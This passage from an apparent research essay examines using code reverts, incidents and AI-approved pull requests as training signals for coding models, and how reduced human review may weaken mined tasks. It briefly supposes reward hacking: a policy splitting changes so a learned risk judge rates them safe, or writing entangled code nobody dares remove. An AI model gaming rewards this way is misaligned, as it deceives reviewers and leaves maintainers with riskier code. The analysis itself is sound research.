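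Reverts and incidents would be difficult to use directly as rewards, partly because they are rare. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, each outcome carries about 0.011 bits of information on average. Almost 90 such outcomes would carry as much information as one pass-or-fail verdict on a task with a 50% pass rate. A team also merges only one of the possible solutions to a problem, so GRPO would have no group of outcomes to compare.

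A model that predicts outcomes could score several attempts before anyone merged them. Meta's risk score makes such predictions for submitted changes, and Adams and colleagues describe using it to decide which ones need human review. As a reward, it would have the same weakness as any learned judge. A policy might learn to make a change look safe, for example by splitting it into small pieces, without making the change as a whole any safer.

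The other difficulty is assigning blame. Suppose one agent copies the shop's date code, and a year later another agent causes an incident by updating only one copy. A simple reward would penalise the second agent but not the first, which created the duplication. Engineers could trace the problem back to the first change, provided they still understood how the code had developed. A policy rewarded only for avoiding reverts might also learn to write code so entangled that nobody dares to remove it.

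### Tasks mined from AI-approved changes

Developers turn old pull requests into training tasks, so changes in how people review code today could affect later models. Tasks made from pull requests approved by AI will presumably contain less human judgement. How much this matters depends on what people stop contributing.

Losing only the human approval may do little harm, because the reward in a typical mined task comes from running tests, not from the reviewer's comments. If a person reports a real problem and an AI system supplies a sound fix and a fair test, the task can still be useful even if no person approved the change. In one documentation fix at Anthropic, described by Help Net Security, a page confused a customer and a product manager asked whether a correction was under way. Claude then wrote the correction, but people had judged that the page was misleading.

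The harm is greater if the same model writes both the fix and the test. Suppose the shop's accounts department ends each month at midnight in New York, but an agent writes code that uses midnight in London. The agent's test would fail on the old code and pass on its fix, so the task would get through the usual screening. A reviewer from the accounts team might have caught the mistake. Without that review, training would reward the next policy for using London time.

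The changes that AI systems approve alone at Anthropic and Meta are mostly low-risk, such as wording, documentation or the removal of unused code. Many would make poor training tasks anyway. People still review much of the code that requires difficult judgement, so the share of AI-only approvals overstates how much valuable human signal has been lost. AI systems could quickly take over more of that review, since Anthropic's reviewer approved nothing when the company launched it in March 2026.

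The share of changes that people review can also fall while the number stays the same. Suppose a project used to merge 1,000 changes a month, all carefully reviewed by people, and now merges 3,000, of which people carefully review 1,000. The share has fallen to a third, but the amount of human judgement hasn't changed. A developer could train a model on those 1,000 changes if the project recorded which ones they were. In practice, Newman and colleagues found that reviews had become less thorough, and a human name on an approval doesn't show how closely anyone read the code.

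The shift to AI review is best documented in companies' private code, while the largest published collections of mined tasks come from public projects on GitHub. Zhong and colleagues found that AI agents were already reviewing changes in such projects alongside people by late 2025. Private companies could mine tasks from their own repositories, but they seldom disclose whether they do. The evidence therefore supports expecting human judgement per task to decline more strongly than it supports any estimate of how far it has declined.

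A developer could test the inference by training two copies of one model, one on tasks from changes that people had carefully reviewed and the other on tasks from changes that only AI had approved. The two sets would need to match in size, difficulty and type of change, because otherwise the AI-approved set would contain mostly easy work. The developer could then run tests to compare how often each model produced working code. Experienced maintainers would have to review the code, without knowing which model had written it, to find out whether the models had learned different standards of design.
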